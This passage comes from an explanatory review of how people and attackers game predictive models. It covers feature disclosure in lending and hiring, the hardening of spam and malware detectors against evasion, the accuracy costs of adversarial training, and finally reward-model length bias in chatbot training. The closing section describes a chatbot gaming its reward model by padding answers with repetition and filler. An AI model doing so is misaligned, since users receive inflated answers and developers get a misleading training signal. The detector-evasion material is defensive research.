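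This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If half of pupils have family support, that alone adds 1 bit to the limit, yet a school could keep its loss to 1 bit just by forecasting a 50% chance for everyone. The guarantee also requires the hidden cause to be unrelated to the causal feature. If supportive families make their children study more, studying appears to have a larger effect in clean data than it really does, and pupils who study more to please the school will do worse than the model predicts.

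In simulations, whether the causal-only model did better depended on which feature was easier to change. When the correlated feature was much easier to change, people faked it, and the model that used it did much worse than the causal-only model. When the causal feature was much easier to change, people mostly left the correlated one alone, so it still predicted the hidden cause well and the causal-only model did slightly worse than the model that used both.

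Góis and colleagues found the same patterns with real incomes and ages from a credit dataset, treating income as a cause of repayment and age as merely correlated with it. But they generated the repayments from their own formula, so the experiment could not test whether income causes repayment. They also let the simulated applicants change their age. A real lender can check dates of birth, so it has little reason to drop age to prevent gaming.

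### Disclosing a feature so that it stops working

A firm may benefit from losing a correlated feature if people then invest in a causal one. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, model an employer that cannot observe talent. The employer relies on education, which makes workers more productive and is easier for talented people to obtain, and on a correlated feature that anyone can fake with almost no effort. People don't know to fake the correlated feature while it is secret, but once the employer discloses it, everyone fakes it and it becomes useless.

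Suppose half of applicants are talented. A talented worker produces 1.6 times the salary and an untalented one produces nothing, but education raises either worker's output by 0.4 times the salary. The correlated feature is present in 80% of talented applicants and 20% of the others. The paper's formulas then give these profits per applicant, as multiples of the salary. Which row applies depends on what education costs each group.

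| Who gets educated under secrecy | Who gets educated after disclosure | Profit under secrecy | Profit after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 0.14 | 0 |
| Nobody | Only the talented | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Nobody | Everyone | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Everyone | Everyone | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Under secrecy, talented applicants may skip education because the correlated feature already sets most of them apart. After disclosure, education is the only way to stand out. The firm gains most if only the talented then get educated, because it can identify them perfectly. If everyone gets educated, the firm gains only if education raises workers' productivity by at least 0.34 in this example. If disclosure does not change who gets educated, the firm only loses information.

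Publicly committing to ignore the feature would have the same effect in this model, so the result also supports removing it. An ablation test would not show this benefit. But applicants usually lose when the firm gains, because they pay for education they did not need before. The model also assumes that nobody can fake a degree.

### A feature on which the two tests disagree

Suppose a lender considers giving better terms to borrowers who set up automatic repayments. Setting them up takes a few minutes, so a lender who judged features only by how hard they are to game would leave this one out of the model. Under the causal test, the lender would keep it if automatic repayment makes people more likely to repay.

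In an invented example, 20% of borrowers already use automatic repayment, and 4% of them default, compared with 12% of the rest, so the overall default rate is 10.4%. Once the lender rewards the feature, everyone signs up, and it no longer helps the lender tell borrowers apart. The manipulation-cost test correctly predicts this.

If automatic repayment is linked to fewer defaults only because careful people tend to choose it, the overall default rate stays at 10.4%. But if it prevents missed payments and cuts the new users' default rate to 8%, the overall rate falls to 7.2%. A lender that dropped the feature because it was easy to change would miss that reduction. The lender could find out which case applies by requiring automatic repayment from a random half of new borrowers and comparing the two halves' default rates.

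The benefit lasts only if borrowers keep automatic repayment turned on. Someone who cancels it the day after receiving the money has gamed the feature, so the lender would have to make it a condition of the loan.

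## Malware, spam and fraud detectors under attack

A lender may welcome some of the changes that borrowers make to raise their scores, but the designer of a malware detector has no reason to welcome a change that gets malware past the detector. Unless the change breaks the malware and makes it harmless, the file is as dangerous as before.

The attacker's main handicap is that the malware, spam or fraud must still work after it is changed to avoid detection. A spammer cannot delete the link that the message is meant to deliver. A fraudster with a stolen card number can vary the size and timing of purchases, but still needs the goods delivered somewhere they can be collected.

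Designers also don't need to be fair to attackers, so they can make evasion as burdensome as possible. They do need to protect people whose harmless files or messages the detector blocks by mistake. Even a low false positive rate, the share of harmless items that the detector blocks, can mean many mistakes. If 1,000 of a million files are malicious, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% blocks about 10,000 harmless files, ten times the number of malicious ones. Researchers therefore usually compare detectors at a false positive rate of about 1% or less.

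Attackers can also keep trying. If each disguised version of a file independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 50 versions succeeds is 92%. One success may be enough to break into a company's network, though a spammer needs many messages to arrive. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of security. Better measures are the number of malicious items that can't be disguised successfully and the number of changes the easiest successful disguise takes.

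### Fitting the filter to the spammer's best reply

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which both sides have costs. They started with naive Bayes, the standard spam filter at the time, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent.

1. The ordinary filter flags a message if its total evidence is above a threshold.
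2. The spammer finds the cheapest set of word changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than getting through is worth.
3. For each message that arrives, the new filter works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into it, and adds up their probabilities.

The third step replaces the probability that a spammer would write a message m with the probability that a spammer would send it:

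P(m | spam, after disguise) = sum of P(x | spam) over every original x that the spammer would send as m

The test data had 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer could either add up to 20 words or replace up to 20 with synonyms.

| Spammer's response | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | Not reported |
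| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Using synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When spammers could add words, the ordinary filter missed all the spam, while the new filter caught about as much as the ordinary one had caught without an attack. The ordinary filter wrongly flagged two legitimate messages, while the new one flagged none when spammers added words and one when they used synonyms.

These results overstate how well the new filter works, because the spammer disguised messages to get past the old filter and had no chance to respond to the new one. The new filter was also built with exact information about how hard each change was for the spammer to make. In a lender's Stackelberg game, by contrast, people see the new rule before they respond.

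Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides keep adapting. The new filter still beat an ordinary one in every round, but its performance kept swinging between two levels. Words that spammers added to make their messages look innocent became suspicious, so spammers stopped using them, and the words began to look innocent again. In the running example, a lender that keeps retraining when k = 3 gets into the same kind of cycle.

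### Preparing to lose any few features

A designer who doesn't know the attacker's costs can plan for the worst case. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) assume that an attacker can delete up to K features from each item and will delete the ones most useful for classifying it correctly.

Their method modifies the support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups. For an item with features x and a label y of +1 or −1, an SVM with weights w has a loss of

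max(0, 1 − y·w′x)

The new method changes this to

max(0, 1 − y·w′x + s)

where s is the combined contribution of the K features that most help to classify the item correctly. The loss is zero only if the item would still be safely on the right side of the boundary without them.

This makes the model less likely to rely on a single feature. Suppose a spam message contains four suspicious words, and two filters both flag messages that score at least 2. The first filter gives one of the words 4 points and ignores the rest, so deleting that word gets the message through. The second gives each word 1 point, so the spammer has to delete three. However, the second filter may block more legitimate mail if some of the words are only weak signs of spam.

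Globerson and Roweis tested the method on a public collection of 4,601 emails and on 5,000 from one researcher's mailbox. On the public data, it had a lower error than an ordinary SVM even before they deleted any words. They had trained both models on only 50 emails, so the ordinary SVM may have relied too heavily on accidental patterns. On the mailbox data, the method did better than the SVM for up to 20 deletions. Beyond that, both models did no better than accepting every message, which misclassifies the 40% that are spam.

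These tests show that the method can handle missing words, but it does not account for spammers who add innocent words. It also treats all features as equally easy to delete, whereas the Kenya method moved weight away from the features that people could change most easily.

### Choosing features for accuracy and resistance

How evenly a classifier spreads its weight across features is a poor measure of its security. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained 200 linear classifiers and found almost no correlation between the evenness of their weights and the number of changes needed to evade them. One possible reason is that evenness doesn't take into account how often each feature occurs. For example, spreading weight over words that spammers rarely use makes the weights more even, but doesn't give spammers more words to delete.

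Zhang and colleagues instead measure resistance by simulating attacks. They choose the set of features that maximises

G + λS

where G is accuracy on clean data and S is the average number of changes that the easiest successful disguise takes. A larger λ gives more importance to resistance. Their procedure builds up the set one feature at a time, or starts with all the features and drops one at a time. At each step it refits the model and attacks it again for every candidate. This takes much more computing than ordinary feature selection, but the designer can do it before putting the detector into use.

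They first tested it on spam, using 500 words as the full set of features and a false positive rate of 1%. Without an attack, the new method and ordinary feature selection did not differ significantly in the share of spam they caught. Under attack, the new method always caught significantly more. But an attacker who knew which words the filter used and could change up to 20 words in each message could get past both methods almost every time, even with only a rough copy of the filter.

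The second test used about 11,600 PDF files and counts of 114 keywords that describe a file's contents. Attackers can easily add objects to a PDF, but removing them may corrupt the file, so the simulated attacker could only add objects. The new method again did better on average under attack, with no significant loss of accuracy on clean data. The results varied more from run to run, and few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker knew the detector exactly.

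In the PDF test, the procedure mostly chose keywords that were more common in malicious files. An attacker who can only add keywords cannot lower these counts to match those of harmless files.

### How removal can make evasion easier

The method just described compares ways of choosing features, and doesn't show that a small set of features is safer than a large one. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, found that a small set can be much less safe, because attackers switch to equivalent features that the detector no longer checks.

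Suppose 96 of 100 spam messages contain the word "cheap" and the other four contain "discount". Of 100 legitimate messages, two contain "cheap" and three others contain "discount". The table shows the share of all 200 messages that each filter classifies correctly, before and after all spammers switch to "discount".

| Filter | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Flags either word | 97.5% | 97.5% |
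| Flags only "cheap" | 97% | 49% |

The word "discount" was preventing spammers from evading the filter with almost no effort, but an ablation test would show only that removing it loses half a percentage point.

Keeping "discount" as a feature may not be enough either. If only two spam messages had contained "discount" and 98 had contained "cheap", a filter fitted to clean data would not flag "discount", because the word would be more common in legitimate mail than in spam. Spammers could then switch to it. Li and Vorobeychik propose merging interchangeable features into one, which here would record whether a message contains either word. The merged filter would be right 97.5% of the time before and after the switch. On clean data, it would be half a percentage point less accurate than a filter that flags only "cheap".

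The experiments simulated attacks on four kinds of classifier, using two collections of email and a set of internet advertisements. Once attackers responded, the classifiers generally needed more features than the number that gave the lowest error on clean data. On one email collection, merging features often beat methods designed specifically to resist attacks, but it did relatively poorly on the other.

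Their more general method chooses the weights while simulating the attacker's response, and uses a LASSO penalty to limit the number of features. It did better than the alternatives on all three datasets. It kept more features as the attacker grew stronger.

*Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) argues for the opposite policy, using feature selection as a defence. It compares models by the smallest change to an item that evades detection, normalised to allow for different numbers of features. This choice of measure can affect which model looks safer. If evading one filter takes changes to five of its 100 features, and evading a smaller filter takes changes to two of its ten, the smaller filter looks safer by proportion (20% against 5%) but takes fewer changes to evade. If every change takes the attacker the same effort, the number of changes is the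 better measure.

### Features that malware cannot do without

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines a conserved feature as one that an attacker cannot change in isolation without breaking the malware. A malicious PDF that works by running a script, for example, needs the objects that hold and start the script. In a spam filter, a conserved feature might be the presence of a link.

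They hardened detectors by repeated retraining:

1. The designer fits a detector to ordinary data.
2. A simulated attacker changes the features of each malicious training file to make it look harmless.
3. The designer adds the disguised versions to the training data, labels them malicious and refits the detector.
4. The designer repeats these steps until the attacker finds nothing new or the process reaches a set limit.

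In the usual version, the simulated attacker may change any feature. This can produce files that could not work as malware, and a detector that learns to flag them may start flagging harmless files too. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that earlier retraining had drastically increased false positives. To avoid this, it allows only small changes to a file's structure. Tong and colleagues instead allow any change that does not alter the conserved features.

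They then tested the detectors with an automated attack that disguised real malicious files and checked that each one still behaved maliciously. The table gives the share of 100 malicious files for which the attack failed.

| Detector | Conserved features | Ordinary training | Retraining, any feature may change | Retraining, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File structure, 6,087 features | 8 | 16% | 62% | 87% |
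| File structure, 961 features | 7 | 2% | 70% | 100% |
| File content, 135 yes-or-no features | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fixing the conserved features also preserved more accuracy on clean data. The AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks malicious files above harmless ones, was at least about 99.8% for all three detectors. When the simulated attacker could change anything, the two structure-based detectors had an AUC above 99%, but the detector with 961 features caught noticeably less malware at false positive rates below 1%.

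A designer who favours removal might keep only the conserved features. Tong and colleagues tried this with the eight conserved features of the first detector, and the automated attack failed every time. On clean data, however, the reduced detector missed 11% of malware at a false positive rate of 4%, which the researchers considered impractical. Conserved features often also occur in harmless files, so they are weak evidence that a file is malicious.

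Designers cannot find conserved features, the ones malware needs in order to work, by looking for the best predictors. When researchers used a LASSO penalty to cut one malware detector to eight features, only three were conserved, and the result was easy to evade. They had to identify conserved features by testing which changes stopped malware from working.

The other features also provide a backup if the list of conserved features is wrong. In one test, malware hid its conserved features by exploiting a flaw in how the content-based detector read files. A detector using only those features failed every time, but the one retrained on all the features withstood 98% of the attacks.

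Training against a single real attack gave worse protection. It raised the two structure-based detectors' resistance to that attack to 96% and 98%, but a different attack defeated detectors trained this way almost every time. The versions with fixed conserved features withstood the second attack completely.

Recording a feature less precisely can help too. The content-based detector withstood the automated attack only 2% of the time when it used actual values, such as how often a keyword occurred, but every time when it recorded only whether each value was zero, although this version did less well against another attack. Medicare made a similar change when it stopped paying more for severe diabetes than for mild diabetes. Both changes partially remove a feature, because the model keeps it but loses detail that people can manipulate.

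### Making harmless additions useless

Attackers can often change a feature more easily in one direction than in the other. They can add pointless file operations to malware, but removing an operation may break the malware. They can delete a trusted company's digital signature from a program, but cannot easily get that company to sign their malware.

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) used a monotone classifier, whose output can only stay the same or rise when a feature rises. If attackers can raise the features but not lower them, they cannot make a detected file look harmless.

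To build the detector, the researchers went through the features and judged how easily an attacker could change each one.

| Feature | Easy to add | Easy to remove | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation on a particular file | Yes | No | Keep |
| Trusted company's signature | No | Yes | Keep, but record its absence |
| Network address contacted | Yes | Yes | Remove |

The researchers dropped five of the 13 feature categories and merged some interchangeable features. For example, malware authors often use packing tools to hide a program's contents and can easily switch between them, so the detector records only whether a program appears to use any such tool.

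The data covered 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. The table below shows how the detectors performed at a false positive rate of about 1%. The last column gives the share of malware that stays detectable whatever easy changes the attacker makes.

| Detector | Malware caught without disguise | Malware that easy changes cannot hide |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all features | 74.6% | None guaranteed |
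| Monotone, reduced features | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| Both combined | 73% | 56% |

The combined detector flags a program if either of the other two does. To keep false positives near 1%, the researchers made each of those two flag fewer programs. This approach protected the detection of more than half of the malware and lowered the detection rate by only about one or two percentage points, compared with almost 13 for the monotone detector alone.

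Incer and colleagues call the 13-point drop the cost of security. They removed features and imposed the monotone rule at the same time, so their comparison does not show how much each contributed to the drop. A designer would want to know this, because the two could need different remedies.

The guarantee holds even if attackers know exactly how the detector works, but it depends on the researchers' judgements about which changes are easy. If attackers find an easy way to achieve the same result without a suspicious operation, the guarantee does not cover that method.

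It also does not cover new kinds of malware that the detector never caught. A monotone detector trained on data up to March 2013 caught 57% of malware at first but only 44% in June 2014, while its false positive rate rose from 1% to 4.6%. The ordinary detector's detection rate fell from 68% to 47%, so both needed retraining.

Microsoft describes the same advantage of monotone models: attackers cannot evade them by adding clean features to malware and have to remove malicious ones instead. The rule also suits detectors that monitor running programs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies it to logs of a program's activity, so that each new line can raise suspicion but never lower it, even if the program behaves harmlessly after doing something suspicious.

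### Allowing for the cost of each change

Attackers can change some features freely and others not at all, but many features take some time or money to change. Adversarial training, which fits a model to deliberately altered examples, can account for this by letting the simulated attacker change some features more than others. Work on images usually limits changes to every pixel by the same amount, and the resulting models tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. A uniform limit makes even less sense for a table of features, where one column might hold a website's age and another the form of its links.

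*Adversarial Robustness with Nonuniform Perturbations* limits how much each feature can be perturbed, based on the feature's importance and its correlations with other features. In tests on malware, credit risk and spam, this made models more robust to realistic attacks than uniform limits did. But importance and correlations don't show how hard a feature is to change, just as Tong and colleagues could not find conserved features from statistics alone. A designer with direct evidence of that difficulty, like that from the Kenya experiment, could set the limits more accurately.

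A detector needs protection against the easiest way to evade it, rather than the average one. In Allagan and colleagues' phishing study, removing most of the features left the median effort needed for evasion unchanged, because one influential feature was still easy to change. Making that feature harder to fake, or limiting its influence, would have addressed the weakness more directly.

### Why a detector needs a different design from a lender's model

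Kaur and colleagues distinguish outside attacks from gaming that the model itself causes. The two overlap, since spammers also adapt to filters. A clearer difference is that a borrower seeking a better interest rate may game a feature less if its weight is smaller, whereas an attacker gains nothing without getting past the detector.

Shrinking all the weights by the same factor does not protect a detector. If a filter flags messages that score 10 or more, halving every weight and lowering the threshold to 5 leaves every decision the same, and the spammer has to make the same changes as before. The designer has to change the features' relative weights so that an attacker cannot succeed with easy changes alone. The attacker has no reason to try once even the easiest disguise takes more effort than getting through is worth.

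Stricter filters harm innocent people differently from stricter lending rules. When a lender raises its cut-off, some qualified applicants can still get a loan by faking a few points. Most people who send harmless messages don't know how the filter works and don't adapt to it, so a stricter filter blocks more of their mail. The false positive rate therefore limits how strict a designer can make the filter, even though hindering attackers is otherwise desirable.

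A monotone detector gives a file no credit for harmless features that anyone could add, so attackers gain nothing by adding them. A lender that followed the same rule would ignore good phone habits if people could easily fake them, even for applicants with no other evidence that they would repay. Krishnaswamy and colleagues' credit model used nearly the opposite rule. Reporting a value could never hurt an applicant, because the aim was to stop people from gaining by leaving information out.

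## What adversarial training gives up in accuracy

Hardening can also discard information. Adversarial training, which designers of malware detectors sometimes use, is also the most widely studied defence for image classifiers, and researchers have measured its effect on accuracy in detail. An ordinary image classifier can be confidently wrong about a picture after changes to its pixels that are too slight for people to notice. Adversarial training tries to prevent this:

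1. The designer decides which changes an attacker could make to an input, such as altering the brightness of each pixel by a few levels.
2. For each training example, the computer searches for the allowed change that most increases the model's loss.
3. It adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss on the altered example, which keeps its original label.
4. It repeats the search against the adjusted model, and continues until training ends.

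In symbols, the designer chooses the weights θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where x is an input, y is its label and Δ is the set of allowed changes.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task in which a model cannot be both very accurate on clean data and resistant to small changes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Many weak features each equal η·y plus random noise with variance 1.

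Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all of them reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.01 but leaves the signal at 0.03. The average has the wrong sign only if the noise is more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it predicts the label correctly 99.87% of the time.

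Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06. For an item labelled +1, the attacker can lower the expected average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, the normal value for an item labelled −1. The strong feature only falls from 1 to 0.94, so its sign doesn't change.

| Features the model uses | Accuracy on clean data | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weak features only | 99.87% | 0.13% |
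| All features, weighted for clean data | 99.95% | 0.6% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this conflict applies to every classifier. A model that is right 99% of the time on clean data can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. This is because the strong feature is wrong for 5% of items. A model with a total error of 1% can misclassify at most a fifth of these, so it must classify at least four-fifths of them by the weak features instead of the strong one. An attacker can make any of the other 95% of items look like these by reversing the weak features. The model then classifies at least four-fifths of the altered items by the reversed features and gets them wrong, so it is right on at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19% of all items.

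By the same argument, a model with 96% accuracy on clean data has at most 76% accuracy under attack. Each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the best possible accuracy under attack by 19 points.

In the running example, a small weight on the gameable feature was always better than none, because people gamed the feature less when it had less weight. Here the attacker shifts the weak features by 0.06 regardless of their weight, which is enough to reverse their relation to the label. Any weight large enough to change the model's decisions does more harm than good under attack, so adversarial training effectively removes the weak features.

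Removing weakly predictive features by hand can have much the same effect as adversarial training. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues trained a robust linear classifier in the ordinary way, using only the pixels that correlated fairly well with the label. As they added more pixels, accuracy on clean data rose and robustness fell.

Adversarial training does not always reduce clean accuracy. With few training examples, it improved accuracy on MNIST, probably because it stopped the model from relying on accidental patterns. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, and eventually the model trained without adversarial examples was more accurate.

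### Fragile features carry real signal

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether image classifiers use informative features that are as easy to change as the weak ones above. They counted any pattern computed from the pixels as a feature, such as how furry an object looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still correlates after the worst allowed change. A useful feature that isn't robust is fragile. Each weak feature in the example is fragile because a shift of 0.06 turns its correlation with the label from about 0.03 to −0.03.

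Their main experiment trained models on images that look mislabelled to people:

1. The researchers trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They took each training image, say of a dog, and picked a new class for it, say cat.
3. They altered the pixels very slightly until the classifier labelled the image a cat. To a person it still looked like a dog.
4. They labelled the altered image "cat" and trained a new model from scratch on images made this way.
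5. They tested the new model on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They picked the new class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, so that, for example, every dog became a cat. The tests used CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and a simplified version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
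|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class picked by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule version gives lower accuracy than the random-class version but is stronger evidence. With random classes, the alterations may have added a little visible signal for the new class, and the critic Gabriel Goh showed that a model could get a small amount of accuracy this way. Under the fixed rule, a model that learned what dogs visibly look like would label real dogs as cats, so correct answers must come from patterns people do not notice.

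Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features from the data. They built new training images that kept the features used by a hardened model and scrambled the rest. Ordinary training on these images produced a model that was fairly accurate both on clean images and under attack. When they built the images from an ordinary model's features instead, the resulting model had almost no robustness.

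These experiments show that fragile features can be informative, but not that every attack exploits them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular model's weights. Correcting a blind spot need not reduce accuracy, because the model keeps its informative features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how real the fragile features are, and examines them under other training methods, including self-supervised learning, which does not rely on human labels. But a model trained on labelled images still loses accuracy if it can't use these features.

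### The loss on current benchmarks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of hardened image classifiers, lists their accuracy on clean images and under a standard set of attacks. The attacks can change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, and by up to 4 on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a stronger ImageNet model than those on the leaderboard, trained on a collection of over a billion images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles the results for ordinary models.

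| Benchmark | Leading hardened model, clean | Same model, under attack | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 83.9% | 71.0% | 91.0% |

The difference between the first and last columns overstates the loss from hardening, because the best ordinary models also have different designs and training data. Bunzel compared hardened and ordinary models of the same design and found average accuracy gaps of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include many older models. On ImageNet, the average accuracy of hardened models on clean images rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, the latest year in the comparison.

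The best recent models lose less accuracy. One standard design on RobustBench has 94.8% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training and 0% under attack. A hardened version has 92.4% on clean images and 67.3% under attack. It lost only 2.4 points on clean images, but it also trained on 20 million synthetic images that the ordinary model did not have.

Measured accuracy under attack can also be too high if the test attacks are too weak. One model on the leaderboard originally scored 75.3%, but other attacks reduced this to 73.1%.

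### Whether the loss is unavoidable

Part of the loss comes from having too little data. A larger design on RobustBench had 85.3% accuracy on clean images and 57.1% under attack when researchers hardened it in 2020 without extra data. A 2023 version trained with 50 million synthetic images had 93.3% and 70.7%. Training methods also improved in those years, so the extra images may not explain the whole gain. But both figures rose, so greater robustness does not always require lower clean accuracy.

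Combining an ordinary model with a hardened one also helps. On CIFAR-100, a system that mixes their predictions has 83.1% accuracy on clean images and 41.8% under attack, according to RobustBench. Compared with the hardened model in the table, it gains almost 8 points on clean images and loses less than 1 under attack.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that a classifier can, in principle, have both perfect accuracy and perfect robustness if every pair of images from different classes differs by more than twice the largest allowed change. An altered image is then always closer to its original than to any image from another class, so a rule that gives it the label of the nearest original is never wrong. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the classes overlap, so an altered item from one class can be identical to an unaltered item from the other.

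Even when a perfectly robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for a training set of any size, there are families of problems where each problem has a perfectly robust classifier and a simple method learns to classify clean data perfectly, yet every learning method averages less than 51% accuracy under attack. These are worst cases, and real images may be easier.

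*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, a 2026 paper, analyses a model in which some examples are hard, meaning that their signal is weaker than the allowed change. Adding more hard examples to the training set lowers accuracy under attack, so a designer could recover some of the loss by reducing their influence.

Theoretical results from 2026 are mixed. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study classifiers that can draw any boundary between two classes. They prove that if attackers can move each input by at most ε, hardening shifts the best boundary by at most a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth, or a constant times √ε if it has corners. Cutting ε to a quarter cuts this limit to a quarter for smooth boundaries and to half for boundaries with corners. They take this as support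 for the view that robustness conflicts with simple models rather than with accuracy itself.

This result is consistent with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which already covers classifiers of any complexity. The new limit is reassuring only when the total change is small compared with the distance between the classes. In the 10,000-feature example, a shift of 0.06 is tiny for any one feature, but together the shifts move an average item's weak features to the average of the other class. Ignoring constants, the guarantee for finite data also requires between 10^15 and 10^30 examples, even with only ten features and an ε of 0.1.

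By contrast, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that in its setting, except in special cases, adversarial training loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data. Whether the loss is avoidable therefore depends on the data and on which changes the designer allows. For real images, the benchmarks show that much of the early loss was avoidable, but nobody has yet eliminated the rest.

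### When the designer expects the wrong changes

In adversarial training, the designer specifies which changes to the inputs to expect, rather than which features to remove, and the model learns not to rely on features that those changes would make unreliable. This is useful for images, because nobody could list the fragile patterns by hand. If both methods drop the same features, they reduce accuracy on clean data by the same amount.

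But adversarial training discards signal it should keep if the designer misjudges how attackers will change the features. Suppose attackers in the 10,000-feature example can shift each feature by only 0.01. A model weighted for shifts of that size would be right 99.2% of the time under attack, while the model hardened against shifts of 0.06 stays at 95%. The designer has given up more than 4 percentage points of accuracy to protect against larger shifts that attackers cannot make.

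The opposite mistake can be far worse. If attackers can reverse the strong feature but cannot change the weak ones, the hardened model is always wrong, while a model using only the weak features would still be right 99.87% of the time.

The problem is milder in tests on images. The ImageNet model that is 71.0% accurate against small changes to every pixel is only 46.7% accurate when the limit is on the total change, which lets attackers concentrate on a few pixels. The two limits are not equally strict, so the figures are not directly comparable. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, reports that trying several kinds of change exposed failures that testing only one kind had missed.

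The allowed changes can even alter the right answer, and training a model to keep the old label then teaches it a mistake. In a small study with human volunteers, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fitted their original labels. People scored only around 90% on the attacked images, and the researchers predict that models will level off near the same figure.

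The set of changes that adversarial training usually guards against is also wrong for a lender, because it includes attempts by applicants to look less creditworthy. In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) argue that adversarial training is too cautious when people are pursuing their own goals rather than trying to make the model fail. They instead train the model against a range of plausible goals. In their experiments, even rough knowledge of people's goals could improve accuracy, though the gain depended on the task.

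Suppose the label +1 in the earlier example means that an applicant will repay, and everyone raises their weak features by 0.06 to look like a good borrower. The average of the weak features is then about 0.09 for applicants who will repay and 0.03 for those who won't. A lender that expects this can move its cut-off from 0 to 0.06 and be right 99.87% of the time, as on clean data. If only the applicants who won't repay raise their features, both groups average about 0.03, so the weak features no longer help to tell them apart and the lender can be right at most 95% of the time. Standard adversarial training would give 95% accuracy in both cases.

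## Length and style in reward models and language-model judges

A lender has to guess what applicants want, but the developer of a chatbot sets the goal that leads to gaming. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).
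3. The developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Here the chatbot is in the borrower's position, and answer length is the standard gameable feature. Longer answers often contain more useful detail. In the test data for *ODIN* (2024), a method for reducing length bias, people preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. But a chatbot can also lengthen an answer with repetition and filler.

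### A gamer with almost no manipulation costs

Developers usually penalise the chatbot for drifting from its starting behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best response to a reward model, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, set out, is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

In their main experiment β was 0.02. At that value, if one answer scores 0.1 more than another, full optimisation multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^5, or about 148. Real training stops short of this, but few borrowers would respond so strongly to a small reward.

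If the chatbot's answer lengths start out as a bell curve with variance s², and each extra unit of length adds b to the score, the formula implies that the average length rises by b·s²/β. As in the running example, this increase is proportional to the weight, with s²/β in place of k. A borrower's k depends on money and effort, while the chatbot's only constraint is the penalty that the developer chose. Raising β limits padding, but in the *ODIN* experiments it also limited how much the chatbot improved.

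The developer also can't solve the problem by correcting the intercept. Subtracting the same amount from every answer's score doesn't change which answer scores best, and users still have to read the padding.

### Comparing chatbots at equal length

Developers also use language models as judges to compare finished chatbots. In a test called AlpacaEval, a chatbot responds to 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer.

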